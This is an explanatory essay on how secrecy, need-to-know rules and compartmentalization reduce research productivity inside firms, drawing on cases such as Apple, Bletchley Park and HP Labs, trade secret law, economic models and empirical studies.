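# What secrecy and compartmentalization cost research organizations internally

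## What do research organizations keep from their own staff, and why could it slow them down?

Companies, weapons laboratories and AI developers hold knowledge that would lose much of its value if rivals had it. They protect it by limiting who may see it, dividing staff into teams that are barred from sharing what they know, and controlling what researchers publish. A trade secret, such as a recipe, customer list or engineering drawing, is information that is valuable because rivals lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. For an AI company, the main examples are model weights and algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. Algorithmic secrets are undisclosed methods for training or running models better or more cheaply. A leak is any unwanted loss of a secret, whether through theft, an employee's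 carelessness or someone taking it to a new job at a rival.

Measures against leaks also affect researchers. The productivity cost of secrecy is the research output an organization loses to these measures, not counting what it spends on guards, software and vetting.

### Secrecy between colleagues

Terry Lambert, a software engineer at Apple, joined the original iPhone project late in its development to debug the kernel, the core of the operating system. The technology site BGR quotes him as recalling that there were black cloths everywhere and that he saw the machine that did the remote debugging but not the device he was debugging. According to 9to5Mac, he had to sign one non-disclosure agreement before he could read a second, which contained the project's code name. If an engineer in that position suspected a hardware fault, secrecy rules could stop her from asking another team on the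 same product for the test result that would settle the question.

Apple compartmentalized the iPhone project, dividing knowledge of it so that each person or team saw only a part. Organizations usually do this on a need-to-know basis, giving people information only if their own task requires it. STVP's *Keeping Company Secrets* (2024), a Stanford talk on Apple, describes how even relatively senior iPhone hardware engineers had no idea what the user interface would look like until the day of the announcement. Compartmentalization restricts internal knowledge flow, which is the movement of ideas, data, code and results between people in the same organization. The example doesn't prove that this hurt Apple, since the iPhone was an enormous success.

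Staff find it easier to accept secrets kept from outsiders than secrets kept from them. Fortune's *The Secrets Apple Keeps* notes that Apple employees understood why the company hid its products from the world, because many companies do, but found the walls and off-limits areas inside the building harder to accept. Outward secrecy includes publication limits, which are bans, delays or reviews that stop researchers from disclosing results outside the organization. These limits deprive researchers of criticism from outsiders, while internal secrecy can deprive them of criticism from their own colleagues.

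*Secrecy at Work*, by Costas and Grey, describes an extreme case of internal secrecy, drawing on a historical study of Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. Its staff grew from about 200 to almost 10,000. Managers told them not to discuss their work with their families, with anyone at Bletchley they did not work with, or even with close colleagues once they had left their working area. Staff also got into the habit of not asking questions. Some did not know that they belonged to a codebreaking organization.

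In work on high-tech firms, the management researcher David Hannah distinguished two kinds of internal secrecy rules. An access restriction keeps some staff away from a place, system, document or project. A handling procedure governs what people with access may do with sensitive information, such as requiring them to log or mark copies. Rockwell Graphic Systems, a maker of newspaper printing presses, used both. It kept its engineering drawings in a vault that only authorized employees could enter, mostly engineers, of whom it had 200. Those employees had to sign each drawing out, return it, and destroy any copies they no longer needed. The access restriction kept everyone else in the firm from seeing the drawings, while the handling procedure only gave the engineers a chore. Much of what follows depends on that difference, because a chore takes minutes, but a project can fail if staff lack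 the knowledge they need.

### What firms can do about a secret in someone's head

Julia Porter Liebeskind, a management scholar, did the early work on how firms keep secrets. *Knowledge protection in firms* (2018) summarizes her 1996 argument, which starts from the fact that people carry knowledge in their heads and take it with them when they move. A firm can protect knowledge better than a contract between two parties can, because an employer can tell employees where to work and whom to talk to. In *Keeping Organizational Secrets* (1997), Liebeskind grouped the methods into rules, compensation schemes and structural isolation, and concluded that keeping secrets this way is difficult and costly.

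Rules are easy to write but hard to enforce, since no firm can listen to every conversation, and honest employees spend time complying with them. Compensation schemes make it expensive to leave by giving key people shares, spreading promotions over many years, or granting options and pensions that pay out late. These schemes cost the firm money and may also hold on to people who would do better work elsewhere, but they have a large advantage in that an engineer waiting for her stock options can still ask any colleague any question.

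Most of the lost productivity comes from structural isolation, in which a firm puts people in separate teams, buildings or countries so that none of them knows the whole secret. Some multinationals, for instance, give laboratories in countries with weak legal protection only tasks whose full value appears when the firm combines them with work done elsewhere. A thief at such a laboratory gets only a fragment, but so do the people who work there. Because new knowledge often comes from people talking to each other, the firm loses some of what it set out to protect.

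Firms limit what their staff can see partly because sharing information widely gives more people the chance to leak or steal it. Former Google executives said the company shared virtually everything with its staff by default, including information on nearly every upcoming product. In 2017 Waymo, the self-driving-car company that came out of Google, sued Uber, alleging that a former engineer had taken more than 14,000 documents.

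### How the law pushes restrictions inward

Organizations also restrict what staff can see to keep their right to sue over trade secrets, largely regardless of how likely a leak is. *The economic and innovation impacts of trade secrets* (Searle, 2021), written for Britain's Intellectual Property Office, gives the definition that members of the World Trade Organization accept, under which information must be secret, derive value from its secrecy, and have reasonable protection. An owner who neglects the protection can lose the right to sue. In *Abrasic 90 v. Weldcote Metals*, described in *Even If "Secret," Information Will Not Qualify As a "Trade Secret"* (Steinmeyer, 2019), a federal judge in Chicago held that even sensitive and valuable information does not qualify unless its owner took adequate steps to guard it.

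Two former Rockwell employees went to work for a competitor, DEV Industries, one of them after a guard caught him removing drawings from the plant. When Rockwell sued, it found 100 of its drawings in DEV's possession. The trial judge dismissed the case on the ground that Rockwell had been too lax, since engineers and outside machine shops had made tens of thousands of copies. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), Judge Posner of the federal appeals court reversed that decision. He reasoned that when a firm spends heavily on guarding a secret, that is evidence that the secret is worth something and that a rival is less likely to have obtained it honestly. But precautions also cost money and hinder work, so Posner wrote that "perfect security is not optimum security." If Rockwell had banned copying, a team of engineers would have had to share a single drawing.

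A firm's lawyers cannot be sure of getting such a judge. In its guide to trade secrets, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, gives the example of an invented tennis racket maker. The firm has built an unusually good machine and keeps it in an open area of the plant, where employees from every department can see it. They have all signed general confidentiality clauses. WIPO says this probably fails the test of reasonable steps, partly because most of those employees have no need to know about the machine. Letting its own staff see the machine could therefore weaken the firm's case in court, even if no outsider has seen it.

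Practical advice takes a similar approach. *Protecting Trade Secrets With an Effective Need to Know Policy* (Prange and Lukoff, 2016) warns companies that longtime engineers may believe they must know the technical secrets in order to contribute, and that managers may feel entitled to know them because of their position. WIPO advises employees to mark a document confidential when in doubt. *Governance and Management of Trade Secrets* (2023), a guide by The Sedona Conference, a legal research group, notes that the law gives limited concrete guidance on what a protection program should contain. When the standard is vague, a careful lawyer will tend to recommend stricter rules, because the lawyer will be blamed if the firm loses a lawsuit but not if restricted access to documents delays a project.

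However, trade secret law as a whole may well leave firms more open than they would be without it. Searle reports an argument that firms need to spend less on physical and digital protection because they can go to court. WIPO also accepts that a company may open an engineering database to all its engineers because it values their collaboration more than the extra security. The pressure to restrict staff access comes from not knowing how much protection is enough.

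### Where the work gets lost

Secrecy most plainly slows staff down by making them wait for permission. WIPO describes another invented company, with a valuable database of customers' preferences. To use it, employees must explain their reasons to a supervisor, wait two days on average for approval, get a key from the head of IT security, sign an undertaking and go to a locked room on the fifth floor. They stop using the database, or they build a workaround that management cannot track, so the firm loses the benefit of its data and some of the secrecy. Hannah and Kirsten Robertson found similar behavior among real employees at two high-tech organizations. According to Simon Fraser University's *Why employees bend workplace confidential information rules* (2019), people took shortcuts around slow rules, conspired with colleagues to evade them, and disclosed selected parts of the secret to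 outside contacts. Secrecy rules therefore probably cause less delay, and give less protection, than they would if everyone followed them.

When a firm is racing rivals, delay also shortens its lead, which is the time a rival would need to reach the firm's present position without stealing from it. Secrecy is meant to protect that lead, but every week that staff spend waiting takes a week off it. *Knowledge protection in firms* reports that researchers at HP Labs, Hewlett-Packard's research unit, complained of delay more often than of lost creativity.

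Secrecy can also lead groups to duplicate work. Lambert recalled that Apple gave different code names to different groups. Two groups that know a project by different names can run into the same fault, and neither can easily find out whether the other has fixed it. The waste can be worse in research, because most of what a team learns is what does not work, and a team that cannot see other teams' failures will repeat some of them.

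Secrecy can block ideas that depend on knowledge from more than one person. For example, a hardware engineer who has never seen the interface cannot suggest the sensor that would improve it. In Fast Company's *How Apple overcame its culture of secrecy to create AirPods Pro*, Chris Deaver, a former human resources partner at Apple, describes weekly meetings where the company's camera teams shared their progress, their problems and what they needed from each other. Deaver credits the meetings with faster progress on the cameras and says the same practice later helped produce the AirPods Pro earphones. His account is first-hand, but it deserves some caution because he later co-founded a consultancy on this kind of collaboration. The teams he describes shared information with each other while still keeping it secret from people outside Apple.

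For the first AirPods, by contrast, teams worked in silos for months and came together only just before launch, in daily meetings of five or six hours. Teams working separately are not in a position to notice a mismatch between their parts, and the later they find it, the more finished work they have to redo. Restrictions can also prevent engineers from testing a product in the conditions where it would fail. Hannah cites a report that Apple had stopped engineers from taking prototypes off campus, so they felt they could not test the products in the field.

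People make worse decisions when they see only part of the evidence. A head of sales who isn't allowed to know how a product works will sometimes promise what it cannot do. Compartments also give teams a respectable excuse for withholding information. Deaver recalls hoarded information, personal agendas and infighting, usually because a team would not share. Costas and Grey add that people may come to value a thing because it is secret, and that organizations used to secrecy hide more than they need to. A manager in such an organization could easily overrate a result that few colleagues have been able to challenge.

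The effect of secrecy rules on motivation may depend on the type of rule. Hannah (2005), in *Should I Keep a Secret?*, interviewed 111 employees of two high-tech organizations. Employees who were more familiar with access restrictions felt less obliged to protect trade secrets, while those more familiar with handling procedures felt more obliged. One reading is that employees take access restrictions as a sign of distrust and handling procedures as a sign of trust. The study found only a correlation, so it cannot establish that the rules changed employees' attitudes. Slepian, Anicich and Halevy (2024), in *Research: How Keeping Organizational Secrets Impacts Employees*, find that keeping an organization's secrets brings stress and isolation, but also a sense of status and purpose. Only people who know the secret get those benefits, and compartmentalization reduces their number.

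Secrecy also makes hiring harder. A scientist who cannot publish has less to show her next employer, and a non-compete clause limits where she can go, so she may ask for more money or take a job elsewhere. New hires need time to learn what they can share and with whom. Deaver repeatedly heard new Apple employees ask how to tell who was allowed to know what, and say that they did not want to end up fired or in jail.

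### Why the total is hard to measure

Rockwell could count the drawings it found at DEV, but not the improvements its engineers would have made if more of them had been free to browse the vault. Discoveries that nobody made and people who never applied leave no record, unlike the guards' wages, which appear in the accounts.

Staff can report only some of the ways secrecy slows them down. They notice when they are waiting for access, but not when they miss an idea that a colleague they have never met would have given them, which may be why delay came up so often at HP Labs. Most of the staff at Bletchley Park did not know what they were really working on, so they could hardly have said what they were missing.

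Secretive organizations also seldom let researchers in. Costas and Grey could study Bletchley because the British government had declassified most of the documents after the first partial revelations in 1974. Liebeskind reported in 1997 finding very little on organizational secrecy in an extensive search, and Costas and Grey still found remarkably little when they wrote their book. Surveys don't fill this gap because, as Searle points out, firms are reluctant to describe their secrecy strategy or even admit that they have secrets, and some surveys get few replies. Court records cover only disputes that reach a court. The organizations that let researchers in are probably less strict about secrecy. If so, the published studies understate the harm secrecy does at the strictest ones.

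Simply comparing secretive firms with open ones doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy either. Apple is both secretive and very productive, and Fortune presents the link between the two as Apple's challenge to conventional management wisdom. But Apple also had money, talented engineers and products that people wanted, and there is no otherwise identical company without the secrecy to compare it with. Economists get closer to a fair comparison when American states change their trade secret laws at different times, because they can compare firms in one state with firms in another. Searle considers such natural experiments fairly robust but warns that the two groups of firms may differ in unobserved ways.

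## When does it pay to let fewer people know a secret?

Because the losses are so hard to observe, economists have also used theoretical models to work out what a profit-seeking firm should do. Rønde's *Trade Secrets and Information Sharing* (2001) models a firm whose employees work more efficiently if they share its secrets. The law protects those secrets weakly, so a rival can get them by hiring someone who knows them. The firm chooses how widely to share them, knowing that rivals may bid for its staff. The damage from a leak depends on how hard the firms then compete.

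Rønde finds that sharing a secret with fewer people benefits a firm most when doing so barely reduces efficiency. Rockwell, which made printing presses, would have lost almost nothing by keeping its drawings from the accounts department, but it would have lost a great deal by keeping them from its engineers.

Limited sharing also pays best when competition is neither very tough nor very weak. Some invented numbers help to explain this. Suppose a firm earns $100 million a year while it alone has a secret, and one employee knows it. A rival without the secret earns nothing. If the rival hires the employee, the two firms earn equal profits, and the size of those profits depends on how fiercely they compete:

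- If competition is very tough, they cut prices until each earns $5 million. The rival will offer the employee at most $5 million, so the firm can keep her for that.
- If competition is very weak, perhaps because they serve different customers, each earns $90 million. The firm loses only $10 million if she goes, so it can let her go.
- In between, each earns $40 million. The rival will offer up to $40 million, and the firm pays it because losing her would cost $60 million.

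An informed employee therefore costs the firm most in the middle case. When competition is weak, a firm may gain from staff changing jobs, since it can hire its neighbors' people too. Fosfuri and Rønde, in *High-Tech Clusters, Technology Spillovers and Trade Secret Laws*, find that when competition is relatively weak, firms have more reason to locate near each other and so pick up each other's knowledge through job moves.

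The result for tough competition holds only if the rival wants profit. A government that wants a weapon design or an AI model for its military would pay for it even if nobody could earn money from it.

### Splitting a secret between people

A firm that wants to restrict information can tell some employees more than others, or it can tell them different things. Rønde finds that telling them different things is more profitable. In the middle case above, suppose the firm tells one of two employees everything and the other nothing. Keeping the informed one costs $40 million. Now suppose each knows half of the secret and neither half is useful alone. The rival has to hire both but can spend only $40 million in total, or $20 million each. The firm can block it by matching the $20 million offer to just one of them, and both employees still have some information to work with.

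The saving from splitting a secret between two people disappears if they agree to move only together. It shrinks if half the secret is useful by itself, or if they tell each other their halves. Splitting can also hinder research. A factory may run well with each worker knowing one step of a process, but when an experiment fails for no obvious reason, the person who could explain it may need to know both halves.

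### Rank, pay and the urge to protect too much

In most firms, people learn more secrets as they rise. Zabojnik (2002), in *A Theory of Trade Secrets in Firms*, models a hierarchy in which each manager knows the secrets of their own level and every level below. The firm therefore loses more if someone leaves after a promotion. Zabojnik concludes that managers may overpay their subordinates and protect the firm's secrets too much. In a survey of the economics of trade secrets for the European Commission, the law firm Baker & McKenzie explains that the extra pay discourages subordinates from leaving but may cost the firm too much.

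A manager may want fewer people to know a secret because it protects the manager's own bargaining power. Managers can ask for more money when rivals would like to buy what they know, but a subordinate who takes the same secrets elsewhere first weakens that claim. If so, the managers who decide who may know a secret benefit personally from keeping the number small, while the owners pay for the slower work.

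Rajan and Zingales (2001), in *The Firm as a Dedicated Hierarchy*, ask how an entrepreneur can get employees to protect the source of the firm's profits instead of stealing it. They predict large, steep hierarchies with promotion by seniority in industries that depend on physical capital. Where human capital matters most, they predict flat hierarchies that either promote people or make them leave. A steel company can make employees wait years for access to the source of its profits because they cannot take the mill with them if they quit. A consultancy can hardly stop its consultants from learning the business, so it has to give the best ones a stake in the firm.

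A researcher who leaves an AI lab can take an algorithmic secret but not the data center needed to use it. HP Labs was in a similar position. According to *Knowledge protection in firms*, only a few businesses had the infrastructure to profit from most of the lab's research, and there was no secondary market for stolen results.

Informing more people can also cost a founder less than expected, because those people then compete with each other. *From Thought to Practice* (Baccara and Razin, 2002) models an innovator who needs partners to develop an idea. Everyone the innovator tries to recruit learns the idea, and can turn down the offer and start a rival team. Suppose the law gives no protection until the product is finished, and then grants a patent. If the product takes two people and bargaining is nearly frictionless, the innovator still keeps 1 − 1/e of the profits, or about 63%. As the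 number of people needed grows without limit, that share falls only to 1/e, or about 37%.

The innovator keeps so much because a recruit has poor prospects if she refuses the offer. She would have to compete with everyone else who knows the idea to make the next offer, and each new person she approached would become another competitor. She therefore accepts less.

In Baccara and Razin's model, the staff of a very large project receive 63% of its profits. They are paid for what they know, not for what they produce, so a firm that tells its staff less could save on wages even if nothing would have leaked. That saving moves money from employees to owners without producing any research, and a firm could increase its profit this way while getting less done.

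### How many people should know? An illustrative calculation

None of these models gives the number of people who should know a secret, but a much simpler calculation can. The figures below are invented and cover one secret for one year. Let k be the number of people who know the secret, and let the value of their knowing it be b·ln(1 + k), where b is a sum of money that sets the scale and ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm rises ever more slowly, so each additional person adds less value. If b is $20 million, the first person adds about $14 million and the fortieth about $0.5 million.

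Each person leaks with a small probability p, and a leak costs L. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is close to pk as long as pk is small. The firm therefore wants to maximize

b·ln(1 + k) − pkL.

One more person adds roughly b/(1 + k) in value and pL in expected loss. The firm should go on informing people until the two are equal, which gives

k = b/(pL) − 1.

| Chance that each person leaks | Cost of a leak | Expected loss per person informed | Best number of people | Value minus expected loss |
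|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $500 million | $0.5 million | 39 | $54 million |
| 0.1% | $5 billion | $5 million | 3 | $13 million |
| 0.05% | $500 million | $0.25 million | 79 | $68 million |

Small errors in k cost little. For the $500 million secret, informing 20 people instead of 39 still leaves $51 million, and informing 80 leaves $48 million. Using a k suited to a different kind of secret costs far more. Telling only three people the $500 million secret gives up about half the value, and telling 39 people the $5 billion secret produces an expected net loss of about $121 million. A firm should therefore put more effort into sorting its secrets by what a leak would cost than into choosing the exact length of each access list.

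The director of HP Labs said the lab had decided to keep as much information as possible open between employees so that ideas would pass from group to group, and had judged that the benefit outweighed the risk. The lab controlled information from partners and customers more tightly. It kept government material on machines with no network connection and destroyed it as soon as possible.

### Where the calculation can mislead

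The calculation treats each person's risk of leaking as independent of everyone else's, which is rarely true. A round of layoffs can make a whole team resentful at once, or a rival can hire the team together. Assuming independence therefore overstates the risk of sharing. In the extreme case where either everyone leaks or nobody does, the chance of losing the secret is p, the same as for one person, whether 3 people know it or 300, so informing one more person adds no risk.

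Dependence can also increase the risk of adding someone. A leaker is harder to find among 40 suspects than among three, so each person may feel safer about talking. Suppose that adding one person to a group of 39 raises each person's risk of leaking from 0.1% to 0.101%. The newcomer then adds about 0.14 percentage points to the total risk instead of 0.1, and $0.7 million to expected losses instead of $0.5 million.

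If an outside hacker is equally likely to take everything at once whatever the value of k, keeping colleagues uninformed doesn't reduce that risk. A high risk of hacking is then a reason to share more inside the firm. If a hacker has an even chance of getting the $500 million secret anyway, an employee's leak does only half as much expected damage, and the best k rises from 39 to 79. The opposite is true if the hacker gets in through employees' accounts, because each account with access is then another way in, and its risk should be included in p.

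Limiting who knows a secret is also more useful when people could remember it and take it with them. Waymo accused one engineer of taking more than 14,000 documents, far more than anyone could memorize. With files like these, limits on bulk copying can remove much of the danger while still letting employees read and discuss them. Such limits can also help protect model weights, which are far too large to remember, but not an algorithmic secret that a researcher could explain in an afternoon.

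The biggest weakness is probably the logarithm, which gives the fortieth person a small value even if that person is the only one who has seen the same fault before. It would be better to judge people individually and tell someone if the expected value of their knowing exceeds their own p times L. For the $500 million secret, an engineer with a 0.01% chance of leaking is worth telling if her expected contribution is more than $50,000. A need-to-know rule is stricter, because it ignores what she might contribute to someone else's task. But managers can't calculate this accurately either, since they seldom know in advance who will have the useful idea.

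Using the logarithm also means assuming diminishing returns. If new ideas come mostly from pairs of people comparing what they know, returns may increase instead. Halving a group from 80 people to 40 cuts the number of possible pairs by about three quarters, from 3,160 to 780. If every pair were equally productive, the firm would do best to tell either hardly anyone or everyone who could help. Returns are unlikely to rise that steeply in real groups, because nobody has time to talk to 79 colleagues. Still, how much a firm loses by restricting a secret depends heavily on whether returns diminish or increase as more people are told.

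### Making people safer to tell

Because only the product of p and L matters, lowering either one can make it worthwhile to inform more people. Vetting lowers p. In the example, halving p with the original 39 people informed saves about $9.8 million in expected losses, and then telling 40 more people gains the firm another $3.9 million. A vetting program that halved the risk would therefore be worth up to $13.6 million a year for this one secret, and a manager who counted only the leaks it prevented would undervalue it.

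*Knowledge protection in firms* proposes that firms restrict internal communication less when they trust their employees, when they invest in legal protection, and when a leak would do little harm. At HP Labs, staff described training, mentoring and shared norms as their main protection. Several added that someone responsible for a serious breach could lose their job at HP and the chance of one at similar companies. On one software project, the lab put identifying tags in copies of the source code so that it could trace a leaked copy. The tags delayed the project, but everyone who needed the code got it. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from interviews with five people at a single site.

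Pay can also make staff less likely to leak secrets. *Trade secret protection, multinational firms and international trade* (Klein, 2023) models companies that have to share secrets with employees to different degrees and use pay to remove the employees' incentive to steal them.

Legal protection can lower both p and L, because the threat of a lawsuit deters some people and a court can stop a rival from using what it took. *The optimal scope of trade secrets law* (Franzoni and Kaushik, 2015) models a contest in which one firm spends money to guard its knowledge and a rival spends money to obtain it. For any given effort by the two firms, trade secret law makes disclosure less likely. If stronger law lets firms relax restrictions on staff as well as physical security, they should share more with their staff when the law gets stronger, and some evidence suggests that they do.

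A non-compete clause also makes it harder for a rival to hire an informed employee, but it limits what a researcher can gain from doing good work. According to the Commission's survey, *Trade secret laws, labor mobility, and innovations* (Motta and Rønde, 2002) compared such clauses with strong trade secret protection plus bonuses for successful research, and concluded that the combination may be better for both profits and inventiveness.

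Vetting and law help least with the most valuable secrets. If a leak would cost $5 billion, halving p raises the best number of people to tell only from three to seven, and p would have to fall to a tenth of its original level before the firm could again tell 39. Vetting and law may also fail to stop the most dangerous thieves, since vetting employees doesn't stop an outside hacker and a foreign intelligence service has little to fear from a lawsuit.

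## Do firms that fear leaks share less internally?

American states changed their trade secret laws at different times, so economists can check whether firms share more once the law better protects their secrets. The states' rules came from English common law and differed considerably. Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018), in *Trade secrets and innovation*, describe the Uniform Trade Secrets Act of 1979 as an attempt to standardize them. Each state could choose whether to adopt this model text, and 47 had done so by 2013.

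Andreicovici, Bormann and Hombach (2025), in *Trade Secret Protection and the Integration of Information Within Firms*, used the gaps between those dates to compare firms in states with and without the act. Both groups faced the same falling computer prices and recessions, so if sharing grew faster where the act applied, the act was a likely reason.

They measured sharing by the percentage of a firm's sites connected to its enterprise management system, the software that records things like orders, stock and costs. A firm with four of its ten plants and offices on the system would score 40%. Managers at the other six would have to ask for figures that their colleagues could look up.

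Once the act protected them, firms connected more of their sites to the system. Those with the most to lose from a leak responded most, as one would expect if fear of leaks had held them back. Firms that gained a lot from coordinating their sites responded less. They had probably connected most of their sites already, because going without shared figures would have hurt them more than the risk of a leak.

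Andreicovici and colleagues also find that the extra sharing improved firms' internal information and their decisions. This suggests that fear of leaks had been making their decisions worse. Firms may still have been right to hold back, since a leak under the old law might have harmed them more.

Being able to sue seems to have reassured firms more than the act's requirement to show reasonable efforts at secrecy worried them, at least where business records were concerned. A cautious lawyer could have read that requirement as a reason to connect fewer sites.

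Expansion, rather than fear of leaks, could explain part of the change. *Knowledge protection in firms* cites work by the economist Ivan Png that links stronger trade secret law to higher spending on research and development, and an expanding firm may buy more software for reasons unrelated to leaks. But expansion alone wouldn't easily explain why the firms with the most to lose from leaks reacted most.

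A bigger limitation is that the study measures business information, not research. Connecting two sites might let a plant manager in Ohio check inventory in Texas, but it wouldn't let a chemist read about another team's failed experiments. A firm could also connect every site and still limit what each employee can open. The study makes it more plausible that research teams share less when their employer fears leaks, but it doesn't show how much research they lose.

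### What HP Labs shared and what it held back

*Knowledge protection in firms* looks at research directly, through interviews at one HP Labs site. The researchers had access to more than 60 engineers, researchers and managers there but, for reasons of availability and confidentiality, interviewed only five, for about an hour and a half each: the lab's director, a senior research manager, two research engineers, and a liaison officer who had moved from the lab to one of HP's business units.

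They expected the lab to guard its technical knowledge most closely, but staff worried much more about clients' information. The director had chosen to keep most information open between employees, and the lab mostly disclosed its basic research freely inside HP. Staff did not expect other leading technology firms to spy on them. Exposing a client's data could bring penalties and in some cases criminal liability, and HP could lose future contracts worth a significant part of its turnover. Even within one lab, people shared less when a leak would do more harm, the trade-off Rønde modeled.

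The lab also protected information about current commercial projects, because competitors might work out HP's strategy from what its researchers were studying. A rival might learn this even if it couldn't copy the experiments.

Legal protection made it easier for staff to talk. The senior research manager was guarded about sharing anything, but always made sure a binding contract covered the people in a meeting. The director described legal liability as a backstop for cases where informal measures failed. Hardly anyone mentioned patents, perhaps because they give little protection to basic research in computing. These remarks fit the finding about the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, since in both cases people shared more when they had a legal remedy for leaks.

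Organizations also held information back for reasons other than fear of leaks. HP Labs sometimes kept unfinished work from other HP divisions so that those divisions and their customers would not expect too much too soon. In the liaison officer's new unit, most people worked from home, and managers held information centrally and passed it on as they saw fit. The problem there came largely from people working apart, though someone who measured how much the unit shared could easily have blamed secrecy.

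Staff also made exceptions to the rules. One engineer would tell a colleague something confidential to prevent a serious mistake, and would ask them not to pass it on, but would never do this for an outsider, even if staying silent might hurt that person badly. The liaison officer valued off-the-record conversations because a colleague who couldn't hand over a document could still explain the approved way to get it. A need-to-know rule probably does less damage when staff share a building and can talk like this than when they rarely meet.

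### Why security rules can cost a firm its lead

Staff complained more often about delays from the restrictions than about poorer decisions or stifled creativity, the complaints the researchers had expected. The tags in the source code, for instance, worked well but delayed the project.

Conflicting security rules caused another delay. HP Labs was working with researchers in a developing country whose rules required them to encrypt electronic messages. Because of HP's own auditing rules, its staff normally sent and received messages as plain text. Each rule made sense to the people who wrote it, but the conflict created extra work for HP's researchers.

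Delay matters because firms rely on speed as well as secrecy to profit from research. *Knowledge protection in firms* cites a 1994 survey of 1,478 American manufacturing research labs by Cohen, Nelson and Walsh. The survey found that firms relied most on secrecy and on being ahead of competitors, and that in most industries they emphasized patents least.

How much of its lead a firm loses to secrecy depends on whether the delay happens once or recurs. If tagging a program's source code takes three weeks, the firm launches three weeks later than it could have, with no further delay. A rule that slows all research by 5% sets the firm back about 2.6 weeks every year, or more than ten weeks over four years. This slowdown looks milder on any given day, so managers may be slower to notice it.

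*Knowledge protection in firms* also uses Apple as an example. When Apple hired Russ Salakhutdinov of Carnegie Mellon University to lead its AI research in 2016, it let him blog and give talks, and he announced that its researchers would start to publish. The study suggests that Apple gave up some secrecy because fiercer competition in AI had made delay more damaging. That may be right, but publishing a paper doesn't make a product ready sooner. Apple may instead have needed to offer this freedom to hire academics.

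Five interviews are too few to establish that delay is the main drawback of secrecy, even at HP Labs, because one talkative person can change which complaint comes up most. The director had approved the study and given the researchers access to staff, and the interviewees were information security experts, who may be more patient with security rules than their colleagues. The researchers did check the lab's internal records and found that other staff held similar views about security practices.

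HP Labs kept most information open, so its researchers could already see most of what their colleagues knew. The remaining rules were largely about handling sensitive material, and such rules mainly take up time. Researchers in a strictly compartmentalized lab might lose far more good ideas, but no number of interviews at HP Labs could show whether they do.

### Do firms hold back collaboration between inventors?

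To protect a valuable process, Thomas', an American maker of English muffins, divided it into pieces and told most production workers and supervisors only the piece they needed (Lee and Walsh, 2011, *Intra-Organizational Integration and Innovation*). Seven employees knew every step. The company had kept the secret for more than a century, but when a senior manager with full knowledge tried to leave, it needed legal action to keep the secret from its rival Hostess. Inventive work is harder to divide this way than baking.

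Lee and Walsh surveyed managers of research units in American manufacturing firms and examined patent records. Managers whose units had stronger links to other departments, such as production and marketing, rated their own units as more innovative, and those units held more patents. The links may have helped, but firms may also work harder to connect research units that are already doing well.

They also found some evidence that links between departments helped less in industries where secrecy was especially important. One possible reason is that sharing a secret more widely leads to more leaks, so rivals get part of the benefit. Another is that firms in those industries patent fewer of their inventions, so a count of patents would miss some of what the links produced. Only the first explanation would give these firms a good reason to share less.

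Seo and Somaya (2022), in *Living It Up at the Hotel California*, argue that close collaboration among inventors at the same firm can make them more likely to move to another firm, and that those who move can carry more useful knowledge to competitors. For example, an engineer who worked with the whole team on an engine can tell a rival how the parts fit together, which an engineer who designed one part alone may not know. A firm that fears this may therefore have its inventors collaborate less.

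If firms limit collaboration because they fear leaks, they should encourage more of it when it gets harder for inventors to leave. Andreicovici and colleagues make the same argument about business information, but here it applies to research itself. It also means that a firm can lose collaboration without banning anyone from talking. Managers may give inventors separate projects, and the inventors may never learn that fear of leaks was a reason.

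### Stronger protection for employers can also reduce inventors' output

Making it harder for employees to leave has its own drawback. Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay studied the inevitable disclosure doctrine, which lets a court temporarily stop people from changing employers if they could not do the new job without disclosing the old employer's secrets. In the best-known case, *PepsiCo v. Redmond*, a court barred William Redmond, who managed sports drinks at PepsiCo, from working for its competitor Quaker through May 1995. Redmond had no non-compete clause with PepsiCo and had signed an agreement with Quaker not to disclose anyone else's secrets.

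Contigiani and colleagues followed 353,889 inventors between 1976 and 2003, and compared those in states whose courts had changed their position on the doctrine with inventors elsewhere. They measured output by counting each inventor's patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited more often. Inventors' output fell when courts accepted the doctrine.

Contigiani and colleagues considered whether inventors were combining fewer ideas because fewer people moved between firms, but the data did not support this. Firms had shifted somewhat from patents to secrecy, which explained part of the fall. The evidence best fitted a loss of incentive. Inventors normally gain from producing excellent patents because other employers can see the patents and make an offer, and even an offer they turn down can help them get a raise. Good work earns them less if a court can keep them from moving.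 The researchers could not clearly separate this explanation from the others, and by 2003 only five states had accepted the doctrine.

This seems to conflict with the finding that stronger trade secret law led firms to share more and make better decisions. Part of the explanation is that patents are a poor measure of invention when firms can choose secrecy instead. Suppose a firm makes 100 inventions a year and patents 60. Better legal protection encourages its staff to share, and they now make 110, but the firm patents only half because secrecy is now safer. Its patents fall from 60 to 55 even though it is inventing more.

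Firms adjust their patenting in response to the risk of leaks. *How innovating firms manage knowledge leakage* (Kang and Lee, 2020) examined a 1998 ruling that California would not enforce non-compete agreements from other states. The ruling made it easier for firms outside California to lose staff, and they responded by filing more patents. Since the firms were reacting to a greater risk of leaks, the extra patents are weak evidence that they had become more inventive.

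Png's *Secrecy and Patents* (2017), which studies the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, argues that stronger trade secret law should lead firms to patent fewer technologies, though they may also bring more products to market and patent some of those. *Knowledge protection in firms* reports that Png found patenting fell relative to research spending under the Act, especially in industries with complex products. A drop in patents per research dollar may therefore reflect greater secrecy by firms rather than lower productivity among their researchers.

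Contigiani and colleagues also looked at inventors whose employers were unlikely to replace patents with secrecy. They concluded that a switch to secrecy could not explain the whole fall they had found, so some inventors probably did produce less.

Protecting a secret affects employees differently from restricting where they can work. A firm that can sue over a stolen secret can tell its staff more with less risk, and they can still take another job if they leave the secret behind. Under the inevitable disclosure doctrine, they may lose that job even if they intend to keep the secret. Both kinds of protection could encourage a firm to share, but the doctrine also reduces an inventor's reward for using what the firm has shared. Hannah's interviews with employees are another hint that protection can weaken motivation.

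The two effects can occur in the same firm. In a hypothetical case, if better access to colleagues' work makes each hour of an inventor's effort 5% more productive, but the inventor puts in 10% less effort, output falls by about 5%. With a 3% drop in effort, it rises by about 2%. Neither study measures both changes in the same research team, but the studies suggest that a firm would do better to protect its secrets in ways that leave inventors free to move. Motta and Rønde's theoretical work on non-compete clauses also suggests this.

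## What happens to research when people cannot see each other's work?

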